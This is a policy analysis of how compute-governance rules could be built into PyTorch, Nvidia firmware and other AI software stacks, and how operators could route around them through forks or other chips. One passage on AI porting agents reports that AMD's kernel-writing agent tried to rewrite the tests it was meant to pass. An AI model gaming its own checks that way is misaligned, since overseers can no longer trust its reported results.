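Responsible-AI licences restrict use directly. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed that developers add legally enforceable clauses on how others may use their systems. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023. Such licences cover models including Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. McDuff and colleagues warn that the variety of terms could confuse users and weaken the licences' effect.

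There is much less evidence that people obey these clauses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues that developers need better ways to track adoption of the licences and compliance with them. No public court ruling appears to have enforced such a clause against someone who misused a model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model for intelligence work, which Meta's terms prohibited. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no technical way to stop people running a model they had already downloaded.

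PyTorch would also stop being open source if its licence restricted use, because the Open Source Initiative's standard definition doesn't allow limits on fields of use. A secret weapons programme would ignore the new terms, but honest organisations would have extra work. The person who started the forum thread about PyTorch's licence needed the licence's name to get their employer's approval, and many companies have similar checks. A hospital's lawyer might have to decide whether an ordinary research project complied with the new terms.

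### What it costs to keep a fork

A fork falls out of date unless someone keeps adding the original project's bug fixes and support for new chips. For example, AMD maintained a fork of NIXL, Nvidia's open-source library for moving data between chips while a model answers users. The fork, RIXL, worked on AMD's own chips. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) write in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that maintaining it used up engineering time on a parallel copy of something other companies got for free.

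On 15 May 2026, AMD asked the NIXL project to accept its changes. The maintainers accepted them on 4 June, after AMD showed that they didn't affect Nvidia's chips. AMD has since moved all of RIXL's features into NIXL. It has also moved its work on vLLM from a separate fork to the main project.

Changes to the original project can also break a fork. In 2025, Shan and colleagues asked Nvidia whether it would help AMD adapt its version of another communication library to a major redesign, and Nvidia said it wouldn't.

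New chips add more work. AMD's MI455X uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to write and test many routines for both. Between spring and July 2026, developers proposed well over 100 changes to two of AMD's libraries for the new chip, and closed about a quarter without adopting them. The main PyTorch project accepted basic support for the chip, withdrew it a day later and accepted it again the following week.

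AMD's forks had to support different hardware, though. A copy of PyTorch that only removed one rule would cost far less to maintain. If a company updated its copy for six releases a year, and each update took an engineer three days at $1,500 a day, maintenance would cost $27,000 a year.

Matching all of PyTorch's automated testing, at the $1.5 million a month mentioned earlier, would cost $18 million a year, or 6% of the price of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each. But a private fork needs testing only on the owner's chips and models, so the cost would probably be much closer to the lower figure. Maintainers could raise the cost of a fork by spreading the rule through many parts of the code, but this would also make PyTorch harder for them to maintain.

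Cost alone is therefore unlikely to keep a large company on the standard version. Most companies stay because they have no reason to leave, especially if they meant to report their training runs anyway. Other people also test the standard version, which matters because errors in this software can be hard to notice. Shan and colleagues describe a fault in one of AMD's routines that made a model write fluent but wrong answers and score zero on a maths test. AMD fixed it in June 2026. A company with its own fork has to notice when it needs such a fix and add it itself.

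Even Meta, which has the money and engineers to maintain almost any software privately, shares much of its work. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta adapted its training software to AMD's chips, then contributed the changes to PyTorch, Triton and AMD's own software. Once a project accepts such changes, its other contributors help keep the code working.

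### A default and a binding rule

A rule in the standard version of PyTorch is a default that applies to everyone except those who object enough to remove it. It isn't binding, because a binding rule would apply to them too.

Suppose 100 companies run large clusters, and 97 of them keep a logging rule that comes with PyTorch. The regulator gets good statistics on how much training companies do, and can help those that crossed a threshold by accident. But a company that is secretly training a dangerous model is probably among the other three, so the rule could be useless for finding it.

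A default can still make evasion riskier. An employee has to delete a logging rule deliberately, and colleagues may see the change in the company's records. If the law required the log, a prosecutor could use those records to show that the company hadn't just forgotten to keep it. That risk would matter to a company that fears prosecution, but not to a state that ordered the deletion.

### What a fork can't replace

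A fork of PyTorch running on Nvidia's chips still needs Nvidia's closed software. Nvidia publishes its Linux kernel modules under both the MIT licence and the GPL, so an operator may change them but may not change the rest of the driver.

Even the open modules depend on closed parts. They work only on chips with a management processor, which Nvidia introduced with its Turing generation in 2018, and that processor runs the signed firmware described in the first section. The modules must also match the version of the closed part of the driver. An operator who changed the modules would have to redo the changes for each new driver release or go without its improvements.

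The closed software also comes with a much stricter contract. Nvidia's *EULA* (2025), the licence for CUDA and the driver, forbids users to bypass any "encryption, security, digital rights management or authentication mechanism" in the software. Users must also give Nvidia information it reasonably requests to check their compliance. If they break the terms and don't fix the breach within 30 days of a warning, Nvidia can end the licence. They must then stop using the software and destroy their copies.

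If Nvidia built a safety rule into CUDA as an authentication check, removing it would breach CUDA's existing licence, even without a new law. PyTorch's licence has no similar restriction. But only Nvidia could enforce the CUDA licence, and it might not want to lose a large customer. The licence also wouldn't deter a smuggler's shell company.

The table shows whether a rule in each layer would survive if an operator forked PyTorch or moved to AMD's chips.

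| Where the rule is | After forking PyTorch | After moving to AMD |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Gone | Still there, if AMD's version keeps it |
| Nvidia's open kernel modules | Still there, but the operator can change them | Gone |
| Nvidia's closed libraries, such as cuBLAS | Still there, but other code can do much of the same work | Gone |
| Closed part of Nvidia's driver | Still there | Gone |
| Nvidia's signed firmware | Still there | Gone |

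On Nvidia's chips, a rule meant to bind an unwilling operator therefore belongs in the signed firmware. The closed part of the driver is a weaker choice, because the chip doesn't check its signature. A simple limit on use, like Petrie's usage licence, would suit the firmware best. But a rule in Nvidia's software, however well protected, doesn't apply to other companies' chips.

### Moving to AMD

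ROCm is AMD's counterpart to CUDA. AMD has published the source code for ROCm's compiler and most of its routines, which leaves fewer closed layers where a rule could be built in. Operators who switch to ROCm can keep using PyTorch, so they don't have to rewrite their models from scratch.

They do have to adapt code written for Nvidia's chips. AMD's tools translate CUDA source code into a very similar language called HIP, and most programs then run with little further work, but they may run slowly. For example, Nvidia's chips process threads (small streams of instructions) in groups of 32, while the AMD chips Meta used process them in groups of 64, so a routine designed for one can waste capacity on the other.

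Zhang and colleagues describe how Meta overcame this. The paper has 58 authors from Meta and AMD, which gives a rough idea of the effort. They rewrote routines, improved AMD's libraries and adjusted models to use the AMD chip's larger memory. Training was then as much as 50% faster than with the directly translated code, so Meta's direct translation had delivered as little as two-thirds of the speed it eventually achieved.

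Across ten of Meta's models, AMD's MI350X averaged 101% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, with results ranging from 82% to 130%. Meta now uses tens of thousands of MI350Xs for training. However, the comparison favours AMD, because Meta runs its B200s at 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000. It was also limited to recommendation systems, which choose posts and adverts, and to training runs on no more than 128 chips. Meta has trained large language models on clusters of more than 2,000 MI350Xs but hasn't yet published detailed results.

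AMD is also giving its largest customers a financial reason to switch. OpenAI can acquire up to 10% of AMD's shares as part of an agreement to use 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. By July 2026, OpenAI had been running its models on AMD's newest systems for three months. That month, AMD announced that Anthropic would use up to 2 gigawatts of its chips, starting in the first half of 2027, and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. These companies want cheaper and more plentiful computing and are not trying to get around safety rules.

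AMD is an American company, so the US government could require AMD's firmware to include the same rule as Nvidia's. Each company would then have to build and test the rule on its own hardware, and a regulator would have to check both versions. Each new supplier would add to this work.

### Google's and Huawei's stacks

Developers can program Google's TPUs with JAX and XLA instead of PyTorch and CUDA. Amazon's Trainium chips also have their own software. JAX and XLA are open source, but a closed Google library connects them to the TPU, and most TPU customers rent chips in Google's data centres. Google could therefore enforce a limit on use through that library or in its data centres, even if a customer had rewritten JAX. Customers who move to TPUs to escape Nvidia's control have to rely on Google instead.

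Huawei offers a stack in which no American company controls any layer. Its Ascend chips use CANN, the company's counterpart to CUDA, and developers can write models in its open-source framework, MindSpore. Huawei also maintains an adapter for PyTorch. In September 2025, it promised to publish most of CANN by the end of the year, but to open only the interfaces of the compiler.

Chinese developers have had mixed results with it. In May 2025, Huawei described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. That is respectable for a model of this kind, though below the 40% assumed in the earlier worked example. In January 2026, the lab Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator it said it had trained entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore.

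DeepSeek had more trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train its next model on them, met persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia for training. It still planned to use Huawei's chips for inference. Huawei's stack was therefore good enough for some large projects in 2025, but switching to it could still delay a leading lab by months. An American rule in PyTorch or Nvidia's firmware would have no effect on a developer who accepted that delay and switched. Only a Chinese rule, or an international agreement that China had joined, could require Huawei to add an equivalent.

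### Nvidia's ban on translation layers

Users can also leave Nvidia's chips through a translation layer, which runs a compiled CUDA program on other hardware without its source code. Nvidia's licence forbids users to reverse engineer the output of its CUDA tools to translate it for another company's chips. It also allows developers to use the CUDA toolkit only to write applications for systems with Nvidia GPUs.

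Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024) reports that the ban had been in the online licence since 2021 and later appeared in the installed files. The article suggests that the likely targets were ZLUDA, a translation project that Intel and AMD had both backed and then dropped, and Chinese chip makers that offered to run CUDA code. It was unclear whether the ban covered MUSIFY, a conversion tool from one of those chip makers, Moore Threads.

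The ban does little to keep AI developers on Nvidia's chips. They usually have their own source code, and Tom's Hardware points out that they may still recompile it for other hardware. PyTorch already has a version for AMD, so many don't need a translation layer. EU law also allows some reverse engineering to make programs work together, whatever the contract says. The clause is more of a problem for companies that depend on someone else's compiled programs. It would give a safety rule in CUDA some protection, but only against people who use a translation layer to move to other chips.

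### How much cheaper have AI agents made porting?

Until recently, the engineering work described above was a strong reason to stay with Nvidia. AI coding agents now do much of it. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said that one engineer had connected Claude, the company's AI model, to a rack of AMD MI355X chips and told it to get the machine working. Anthropic had expected a big project. According to *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, Claude worked over a weekend, and by Monday the engineer had a chart showing the model's performance on the new chips steadily improving.

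Anthropic gave investors more details in November. 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get one of the company's models running at a usable speed on the MI355X, compared with 6 to 12 months by the usual method. Claude adapted or wrote nearly all the routines. The work was roughly 60 to 120 times faster, but the figure covers only the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt, not training or the rest of inference. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, suggests that CUDA will matter less if AI can write the code that ties models to Nvidia's chips.

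Anthropic was trying to impress investors, and AMD has promised to invest in it, so both benefit from a striking number. But other evidence also shows large savings. At Meta, Zhang and colleagues used agents that compile translated code, read the error messages and correct the code until it works. If AMD has no equivalent of a specialised CUDA library, the agents can write a substitute. Other agents, which speed up individual routines, succeeded on more than 80% of the dozens they tried and cut development time roughly tenfold.

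Shan and colleagues had a similar experience with a much smaller team. Using agents, about two and a half engineers could fix problems in vLLM and other serving programs on the day a new model came out. They write that this would have been impossible three to six months earlier. AMD now builds such agents itself. In *Tuning GPU Performance with AI Agents* (Bronsdon, 2026), AMD's Anush Elangovan describes agents that measure a program's performance and keep looking for ways to improve it.

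The results still need careful checking. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's routine-writing agent had at one point been scored on the original code instead of its own changes. AMD also had to stop it from rewriting the tests it was supposed to pass. A company that let an agent maintain its fork would need tests the agent couldn't alter and people who understood the results.

Agents also need chips to test their code on. A single engineer can run dozens of agents at once, and Shan and colleagues consider the shortage of stable test clusters one of the biggest risks to AMD's progress. AMD planned to add 2,000 MI355Xs in July 2026 and another 6,000 chips later in the year, but Shan and colleagues expected AMD's developers to still have less than a tenth of the stable capacity available to Nvidia's developers. The shortage is less of an obstacle for an operator who already owns thousands of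 chips and only wants to adapt a few models.

The savings apply to forks as well as ports. If an agent did most of the updating in the earlier example, the fork might cost a few thousand dollars a year instead of $27,000. Maintainers should therefore assume that any company with a reason to remove a rule from PyTorch can afford to.

Agents can't produce Nvidia's signature, so easier porting strengthens the case for putting binding rules in signed firmware. But it also makes it easier to leave Nvidia, so AMD's and Google's chips would need the same rule. An operator who wanted to avoid the rule would then face one main obstacle, which is getting enough chips from a supplier it doesn't cover, such as Huawei.

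## Would the maintainers build the rule in?

A chip maker would have to be willing to write and sign a rule in firmware, and PyTorch's maintainers would have to be willing to accept a default in the framework. Nvidia's managers can order a change to the company's firmware, but PyTorch's maintainers would have to debate a change in public, among engineers whose employers compete with each other.

| Maintainer | Who accepts changes | What a rule could bring | What it could cost |
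|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Company management | Export approvals, proof of compliance, an advantage over smaller chip makers | Foreign sales, customers' trust |
| Google (JAX and XLA) | Mostly Google's engineers | Little that its own data centres don't already provide | Users, who could move to PyTorch |
| PyTorch | Individual maintainers | A shared way to produce reports the law already requires | Users, contributors, some members' support |
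| Volunteers | Whoever runs the project | Almost nothing | Unpaid work, angry users, legal worries |

### Nvidia and the H20

Nvidia set out its position on built-in controls during a dispute over the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within US limits on exports to China. The US government effectively banned sales of the chip in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways for an outsider to get in) in the H20.

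Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which gives two main grounds for suspicion. US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking and location features, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator offered no technical evidence that the H20 had either feature, but US lawmakers were considering requiring them. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reports that Representative Bill Foster said in May he was planning a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

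Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in the Nvidia blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." Reber is a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

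Reber argues that a built-in off-switch is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. The same chips are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar, so a successful attack could do a lot of harm. Reber's post cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting officials decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made users trust it less.

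This is a strong case against secret controls, but CNAS and Petrie didn't propose secret ones. CNAS says its mechanisms need neither covert monitoring nor insecure backdoors. The Clipper chip also exposed private conversations, while a chip that counts its own clock cycles doesn't have to reveal anything about its owner's work. Reber's worry about a single point of failure is harder to answer, because it also applies to public controls.

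The post accepts monitoring software if customers know about it and consent to it. When Nvidia announced the optional service that became Fleet Intelligence, it repeated that its chips had no kill switches. Making the service compulsory for some neoclouds didn't break that promise, because the service's software agent still can't stop a chip. But a company that has to install the agent to buy chips has consented only in a weak sense. Putting a usage licence in firmware would be a much bigger reversal of Nvidia's position.

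Nvidia had a lot to lose in China. Reuters put its sales there at $17 billion, or 13% of the total, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. The laws that the regulator cited carry small fines by comparison. Geopolitechs puts the maximum at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for a company that has only failed to fix or report security flaws. The greater danger was a formal security review like the one China opened into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023. Micron failed it within two months. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying its products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them.

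Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had urged local companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. It is unclear how much of this was about security. China also wants to support its own chip makers, and Geopolitechs reports that scepticism about the H20 rose sharply there after American officials publicly said it wasn't an advanced chip. The accusation may have been partly a pretext, but Nvidia would lose the same sales either way, and a real off-switch would make the accusation much harder to deny.

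### Could export access pay for a control?

In January 2024, CNAS had proposed a way to make controls profitable. It borrowed the idea of advance market commitments, in which a government guarantees demand for a product, such as a vaccine, before anyone has developed it. The US Commerce Department would promise chip makers access to foreign markets if they added specific security features. For example, it could approve more sales to lower-risk customers in China or agree not to extend export controls to more countries. This would give companies a reason to fund the research themselves, so the government wouldn't have to.

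The offer's appeal depends on which chips get the control. Suppose it opened a market the size of Nvidia's Chinese business in that financial year, but half the buyers there refused chips with the control. Nvidia would gain $8.5 billion in sales. If every chip had the control, losing 7.5% of the roughly $114 billion Nvidia sold elsewhere that year would cancel the gain. Putting the control only on chips for the new market would avoid most of that risk, but it would confirm to buyers there that the US government trusted them less.

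A company would also have to believe the promise would last. Nvidia won back permission to sell the H20 about three months after losing it, whereas CNAS expects the hardware work to take at least 18 months. At that pace, the government could change its mind six times during the project, so its promise wouldn't be much of a guarantee unless it were written into a contract or a law.

Pressure from Congress seems to have influenced Nvidia more than any reward. Nvidia announced the neocloud requirement together with a new chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board, and a team to work with the intelligence agencies. Its board had already set up a committee on national security and export controls. These changes make someone at the company responsible for acting on a suspicious report.

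Location reports also affect Nvidia's legal position. According to Reuters, Nvidia had publicly claimed that it couldn't track its products after selling them. The reports help Nvidia show that it took reasonable care, but they make it harder to claim ignorance. If a neocloud's chips stopped reporting and Nvidia kept supplying the company, prosecutors could use the missing reports as evidence that Nvidia ignored a warning.

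A compulsory rule might suit Nvidia better than a voluntary one, because customers who disliked it couldn't avoid it by buying from another American supplier. CNAS expects companies that can build on existing security work to have a head start in complying. Nvidia already has signed firmware, attestation and a monitoring service, while a start-up would have to build all three. Regulators should therefore be careful about writing a rule around one company's product. They could instead specify what a report must prove and let each supplier decide how to produce it.

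### Google, JAX and XLA

Google has nearly as much control over JAX and XLA as Nvidia has over its drivers, even though anyone can read and copy the code. Outside contributors to JAX must sign a licence agreement with Google. The project also bars AI agents from submitting code on their own, so a person has to check anything they generate. According to OpenXLA, the project that maintains XLA, Google tests changes that reviewers have approved with internal code from Google and other hardware vendors. A Google engineer then tells the contributor what to fix.

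OpenXLA also maintains StableHLO, a common format for passing a model's operations from a framework to a compiler. A rule built into StableHLO would reach models from several frameworks. According to OpenXLA's *StableHLO Governance*, Google engineers took charge of technical decisions while the project got started in 2022, with a plan to open the leadership to others later.

Google could therefore add a logging rule to XLA or refuse one that somebody else proposed, but it has little reason to add one. Most TPUs are in its own data centres, where it can measure use directly, and two people with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that it already tracks the location of its AI chips for security reasons.

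A rule in JAX could also drive away customers. Anthropic trains models on Google's TPUs and competes with Google's models, so it would object to software that sent Google the parameter and token counts of its training runs. The software could instead send the reports straight to a regulator or keep them on the customer's machines, but customers would still have to trust code that a competitor maintains.

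### PyTorch and the companies that pay for it

PyTorch is harder for any one company to control. PyTorch's published governance rules give technical decisions to individuals, and no company has a reserved seat among them. A logging rule would be a substantial change, so it would go through several steps:

1. Someone opens a public proposal on GitHub, the website where the developers work.
2. Other developers discuss it, including those who maintain the affected parts of PyTorch.
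3. The maintainers of those parts accept or reject it.
4. The core maintainers, who oversee the whole project, can overrule them.
5. If the core maintainers can't agree, a lead maintainer decides and explains the decision publicly.

A list from PyTorch (2019), updated in April 2026, names Soumith Chintala, one of the framework's creators, as the lead. The core maintainers can remove the lead by a three-quarters vote. A secret safety rule would be almost impossible to introduce through this process, and a public one would need the support of people who expect a good technical reason for it.

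The companies that fund PyTorch have influence, but not a direct vote on code. Under its charter, the PyTorch Foundation has a governing board that manages the foundation and a technical council that coordinates its projects. The first board had representatives from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). In practice, funding and technical decisions can't be fully separate, because the board sets the foundation's overall technical direction and member companies employ many of the engineers who review changes. According to an older version of the governance rules, only Facebook employees could complete the final step of adding code.

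The board is now more international, which would make it harder to agree on an American safety rule. Huawei joined the foundation in 2023. In September 2026, Alibaba's cloud company and the Chinese chip maker Cambricon each gained a seat on the board and one on the technical council, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). More than 250 Chinese organisations contribute to the foundation's projects. These organisations would have good reason to oppose a log that sent data to a US agency, and enough engineers to maintain a fork without it.

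Other members might welcome a shared tool. In October 2026, PyTorch announced that Nebius and Nscale had joined as top-level members. Both are European neoclouds, so Nvidia's new requirement very likely covers them. If regulators in several countries also asked for training records, companies like these could save money by using one open, widely tested program instead of writing their own. The maintainers would probably accept such a program much more readily if it kept its records on the customer's machines until the customer chose to share them.

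Smaller projects are less able to resist pressure and have fewer reasons to cooperate. A volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings gains nothing from adding a compliance rule, but would have to fix it when it broke and answer users' complaints. vLLM, whose contributors include volunteers and company engineers, also makes it easy to leave the project. Its *Governance Process* says that the project designs its code to be easy to fork and that nobody can buy a role in its governance.

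### Asking users for data

Open-source users have objected to much milder measures than a safety rule. In February 2023, Russ Cox, who led development of the Go programming language at Google, proposed that Go's tools collect basic usage statistics and send some of them to Google. The reports would contain no personal identifiers, and Google would publish the data. But collection would be on by default, and many users thought Google should ask first.

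Cox changed the plan about two weeks later so that the tools would send nothing unless users agreed. The feature was released in that form in August 2024. It still helps Google's engineers find bugs, because the users who agree encounter many of the same problems as everyone else. But users could avoid a safety rule that depended on consent, just as they could remove a default in PyTorch.

Asking users for consent doesn't always prevent a dispute. In May 2021, Muse Group, which had recently bought the popular free sound editor Audacity, proposed using services run by Google and the Russian company Yandex to collect usage data from people who agreed to it. Users objected strongly, and Muse Group dropped the plan within two weeks. In July, it published a new privacy policy saying it might share data with law enforcement, which prompted headlines calling the program spyware. Volunteers started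 forks, and the company apologised for the wording and rewrote it.

Audacity's users reacted largely to who would receive the data. A training log would worry users far more, because it would go to a regulator that could punish them.

Yet some AI software already collects data by default. vLLM sends its developers anonymous statistics that include the type and number of chips and the kind of model in use, and an operator can turn this off with one setting. The data collection doesn't seem to have caused a dispute on the scale of Audacity's, probably because vLLM's users are mostly engineers who know how to disable it and the developers use the statistics to decide which hardware to support. To be accepted, a safety log would probably have to be similarly useful to the people running it. Users would see the same statistics differently if they went to a government agency.

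### What the law can demand

A government can order a company to change a product even if the maintainers don't volunteer, but current laws mostly regulate the companies that use open-source tools rather than the tools themselves.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to have written agreements with the suppliers of their tools and components, so that they can get the information they need to comply. The act exempts anyone who publishes such tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is itself a general-purpose AI model. PyTorch's maintainers therefore have no duty to help a developer comply. The developer still has to notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations, and can use any reasonable method to count them.

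The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security standards for digital products, places duties on open-source "stewards", organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software that businesses use. The PyTorch Foundation is very likely one. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some serious security problems, but regulators can't fine it for breaking these rules. People who only contribute code to somebody else's project have no duties under the act.

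Manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026, and most of the act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027. The act does not require software to monitor training. It may make a badly designed safety rule illegal, because manufacturers will have to limit the ways an attacker could get into a product and collect only the data the product needs for its purpose.

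American export rules generally don't cover code that anyone can download and pass on, because it counts as "published", though there are some exceptions for encryption. So Huawei and Cambricon can use PyTorch and help to develop it, even though they are on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. The Commerce Department has much more power over Nvidia's closed software and chips, because it can attach conditions to an export licence.

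These rules also give PyTorch's maintainers a reason not to restrict who can get the code. If they let only approved companies download it and banned those companies from passing it on, the code would no longer count as published, and export controls could apply to it. A logging feature in a version that anyone could download wouldn't cause this problem.

Sanctions can reach open-source projects more directly. In October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed about a dozen people, most of them with Russian email addresses, from the list of official kernel maintainers. The only explanation at first was "various compliance requirements". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change. James Bottomley, another senior developer, later explained that people who worked for companies under US sanctions couldn't be on the list, and that some of those removed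 could return if they proved they had no such connection.

The removals show how quickly US law can change who runs a project when its main organisation and many of its leaders are subject to it. The developers had no public vote, and the delay in explaining the decision damaged trust. But nobody ordered the kernel's developers to add a feature. The removed maintainers' code stayed in Linux, and anyone in Russia could still download it. A similar order against PyTorch's Chinese contributors would help a Chinese fork, which would gain developers and have no American safety rule.

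An order to add a rule to published code might also violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. In 1995, Daniel Bernstein sued the US government because its export rules required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel held 2–1 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. A court dismissed the case in 2003, so it never produced a binding appeals ruling.

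Other courts have since treated code as speech, but with limits. In 2001, an appeals court upheld a ban on publishing a program that defeated DVD copy protection, because the government was regulating what the program did, not what it expressed. A law requiring companies to log large training runs would have a good chance of surviving on the same reasoning, since it would regulate how they use computers. An order dictating what PyTorch's maintainers publish would be much easier to challenge.

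In the case closest to a firmware rule, the FBI obtained a court order in 2016 for Apple to write and sign a special version of its iPhone software, which would have helped investigators unlock a dead attacker's phone. Apple argued, among other things, that forcing it to write code was forcing it to speak. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the court ruled on that argument. The FBI had relied on a general statute from 1789. A law that clearly gave a regulator the power to require a usage limit would be a stronger legal basis, but Nvidia could still raise Apple's argument.

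### Would a mandatory control be a new target?

An attacker who wants to reach many computers has good reason to target software they all have to run. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. The cause was a backdoor in xz, a small open-source compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years contributing useful work and gaining the trust of xz's overworked volunteer maintainer, then added the backdoor after becoming a maintainer too.

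The affected versions had mostly reached only test releases of Linux. If Freund hadn't been curious, they would probably have spread to many servers, where whoever controlled the backdoor could have run their own commands. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, though the attacker's patience suggests that a government was behind the operation.

xz contained no mandatory control, so the case is only indirect evidence for Reber's argument. It shows how much effort an attacker will put into a widely used program, even one that has no special power over the machine. Firmware that can stop every AI chip in a country would be a far more valuable target. A program that everyone must run also takes away a defence that helped to limit the damage in 2024, when cautious system administrators were still using older versions of xz.

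The best reply is that the industry already depends on software with this kind of power. In 2020, attackers put malicious code into an update from the American company SolarWinds, which signed the update and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with no attacker involved. Nvidia also signs firmware that runs on millions of chips, so someone who stole its signing keys or tampered with its releases could already do great harm, even without a safety rule.

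This reply works well for a read-only agent like Fleet Intelligence, which adds little that an attacker couldn't already get from other monitoring software. It is weaker for a usage licence, because owners can currently wait before installing new firmware. CNAS wants its security module to block chips with outdated firmware so that owners can't ignore security fixes, but this would also force them to install a bad release.

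An expiring licence is safer than a remote off-switch in one respect, because it has no "stop" command for an attacker to steal. An attacker who stole the signing key could defeat the rule, but the chips would keep running. To stop them, an attacker would have to keep the licensing service offline until the existing licences ran out. With Petrie's example licence of 6.8 days and evenly spread renewal dates, about 15% of chips would stop on each day of an outage. If every owner kept three spare licences, no chip would stop for the first 20 days, which should be enough time to repair most faults. The spares would also delay an emergency halt by 20 days, so a regulator would have to decide whether outages or delayed halts worried it more.

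A mistake in the firmware could still stop chips immediately. Nvidia, AMD and Google could reduce the danger of an industry-wide failure by writing separate versions of the rule, but regulators would then have three sets of code to check. Releasing each update to a small share of chips first would limit the damage further. CNAS also recommends paying outside researchers to look for flaws, starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of chips already on sale. The prize would give regulators some evidence of how well existing protections work before they made any new control compulsory.
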